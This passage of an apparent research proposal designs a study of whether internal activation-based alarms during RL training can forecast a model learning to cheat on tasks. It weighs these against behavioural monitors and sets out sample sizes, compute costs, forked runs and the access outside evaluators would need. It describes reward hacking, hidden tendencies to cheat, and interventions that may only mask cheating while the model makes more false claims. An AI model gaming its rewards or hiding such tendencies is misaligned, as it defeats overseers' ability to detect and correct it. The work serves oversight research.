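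For traits that a lab can already measure, repair may be the strongest alternative. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude found fixes for ten alignment failures through an automated search. The search needed little computing power, with training runs of about 30 minutes on a single GPU. The best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and outperformed fixes by 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

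Showing a small advantage over these alternatives would take many runs. If 50% of runs end in cheating under the behavioural alarm and 40% under the internal one, the researchers would need about 390 runs in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of realistic size can only show a large advantage, but a developer would probably need to see a large one before rebuilding its training system.

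Prediction and intervention can succeed without a correct explanation of why the model cheats. To test whether their explanation is useful for design, the researchers would use it to build a set of environments in which they expect cheating never to become established. They would compare these environments with a set produced by an automated search on the same budget. Correctly predicting where their own environments would fail would be better evidence of understanding than preventing cheating in a larger share of environments than the search did.

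### Cost and forked runs

One GPU could complete 360 half-hour test runs in about a week. RL on programming tasks needs more compute. Assuming 100 GPU-hours per run, the total would be 36,000 GPU-hours, which is substantial for a university but small for a leading lab.

Nobody could run the full design on a very large model. Fine-tuning and RL took about nine days for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, so 360 repetitions on the same computers would take almost nine years. Repeating its pretraining and midtraining as well would take another 46 years. A developer could run the full design on small models and a reduced version on medium ones. At the largest scale, it could record a dated forecast for every run it already planned to do. Evidence would build up slowly, especially about the hit rate, which counts only runs where the trait appears.

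Forking a run helps with part of this. Suppose an alarm goes off at step 600 of a 1,000-step run. The developer could make ten copies, intervene in five of them and continue each for 200 steps. This would take 2,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 for ten new full runs. The comparison would show whether the intervention works from that point in that run. The unchanged copies would also show how far the outcome was already settled when the alarm went off.

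The forks provide almost no evidence about how often the alarm would work in future runs, because all ten copies share the training history that triggered it. They therefore count as only one success when estimating the hit rate. The 200 steps may also be too few for a suppressed trait to return.

### What each result would show

| Result | What it would mean for the safety claim |
|---|---|
| The internal alarm passes on all three sets, beats the behavioural monitor by a wide margin, and acting on it leaves models safer and as capable | Strong support, for this trait |
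| It passes on new seeds but fails on the larger model or the other family | A lab could use it after recalibrating for each model, but the knowledge does not transfer |
| It passes, but the behavioural monitor does equally well | The measurement is valid but unnecessary, which counts against funding it for this purpose |
| It predicts cheating, but intervening doesn't reduce it | A lab could still stop the run or discard the model, but could not steer it |
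| Inspecting every run at a fixed step works equally well | The inspection helps and the alarm adds nothing |
| Cheating falls on familiar tasks but not on new ones, or the model makes more false claims | The intervention may have hidden the problem, which is worse than a plain failure |
| The alarm misses many events on new seeds | The signal fitted the development runs by chance, and larger models are not worth trying |

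One failure would not refute a research programme, because the study might have tested the wrong signal. Biderman and colleagues give an example in which researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise data they saw late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction.

If supporters of the programme respond to every null result with a new method, no result can count against it. The fairest remedy is for them to name their best two or three signals before the study and say how many failures would change their minds. They could revise a failed signal, but the revised version would need new test runs. When Hoogland and colleagues proposed developmental interpretability in 2023, they listed ways it might fail but did not attach numbers. A funder could ask for those numbers as a condition of a grant.

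Repeated null results would count most heavily against the internal monitor if the behavioural monitor succeeded on the same training runs. That would show that warnings were available and that these internal signals were a worse way to get them. If neither monitor worked, the reason might be that the trait appears without warning.

### Where the evidence would enter a safety argument

Developers increasingly have to explain why they think the risk of using or releasing a powerful model is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. It supports this with separate claims about the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, its training process, and its assessment of the finished models. The report claims only that the training process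 is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

The study's results would bear directly on the claim about the training process, and partly on the limitation, if the alarm had passed on the larger model. Anthropic already treats training as a source of evidence. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on monitoring training that covers attempts to defeat the company's own RL monitoring and the danger of optimising against the evidence.

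METR's October review shows why better evidence of this kind is needed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable. They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The study would test whether a method can do so by measuring its hit rate.

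Suppose a developer puts the chance that a run has produced a hidden tendency to cheat at 5%, and the alarm stays silent. If the alarm has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the silence lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If the alarm has been tested on only three runs with cheating and caught all three, the developer can count on a hit rate of only 37%. With the same false-alarm rate, the silence then lowers the chance only to about 4%. Both figures assume that a tendency nobody has noticed produces the same signal as the cheating in the study. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument, and more test runs on known cheating can't test it.

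### What outsiders would need

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact parts of it, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outside evaluators with extensive access may therefore still be unable to show others the evidence for their conclusions.

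Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting evaluators who help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this commitment and objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. For the study, this objection matters most if the company can decide which runs the evaluators see. They would need:

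- a list of every run in the agreed period, including failed and abandoned ones, so that nobody can leave out the misses
- checkpoints saved at intervals shorter than the required lead time, during fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining
- the state of the optimiser at each checkpoint, the data order, the environments and the graders, without which they can't resume or fork a run faithfully
- permission to read activations, and computing time to do it
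- the right to publish the alarm times and outcomes, whatever they show

Companies are more likely to worry about secrecy and their engineers' time than about storing checkpoints. For a 32-billion-weight model, a checkpoint that training can resume from typically takes about 450 gigabytes, so 50 of them would take about 22 terabytes.

The evaluators could give their frozen code to the company, which would run it on each new checkpoint and return only the alarm times, so the weights could stay in-house. A different team would measure the behaviour, and neither team would see the other's results until the run had ended. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that the code ran on every checkpoint.

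This would also partly meet a demand by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should generate new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could recalculate the hit rate from a table of alarm times and outcomes, which would reveal little about how a company trains its models.

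Outsiders can carry out most of the study without any company's permission, by running RL on open models from two families. Olmo 3's public checkpoints would help them develop a signal. Only the forecasts on the most capable models depend on those models' developers.
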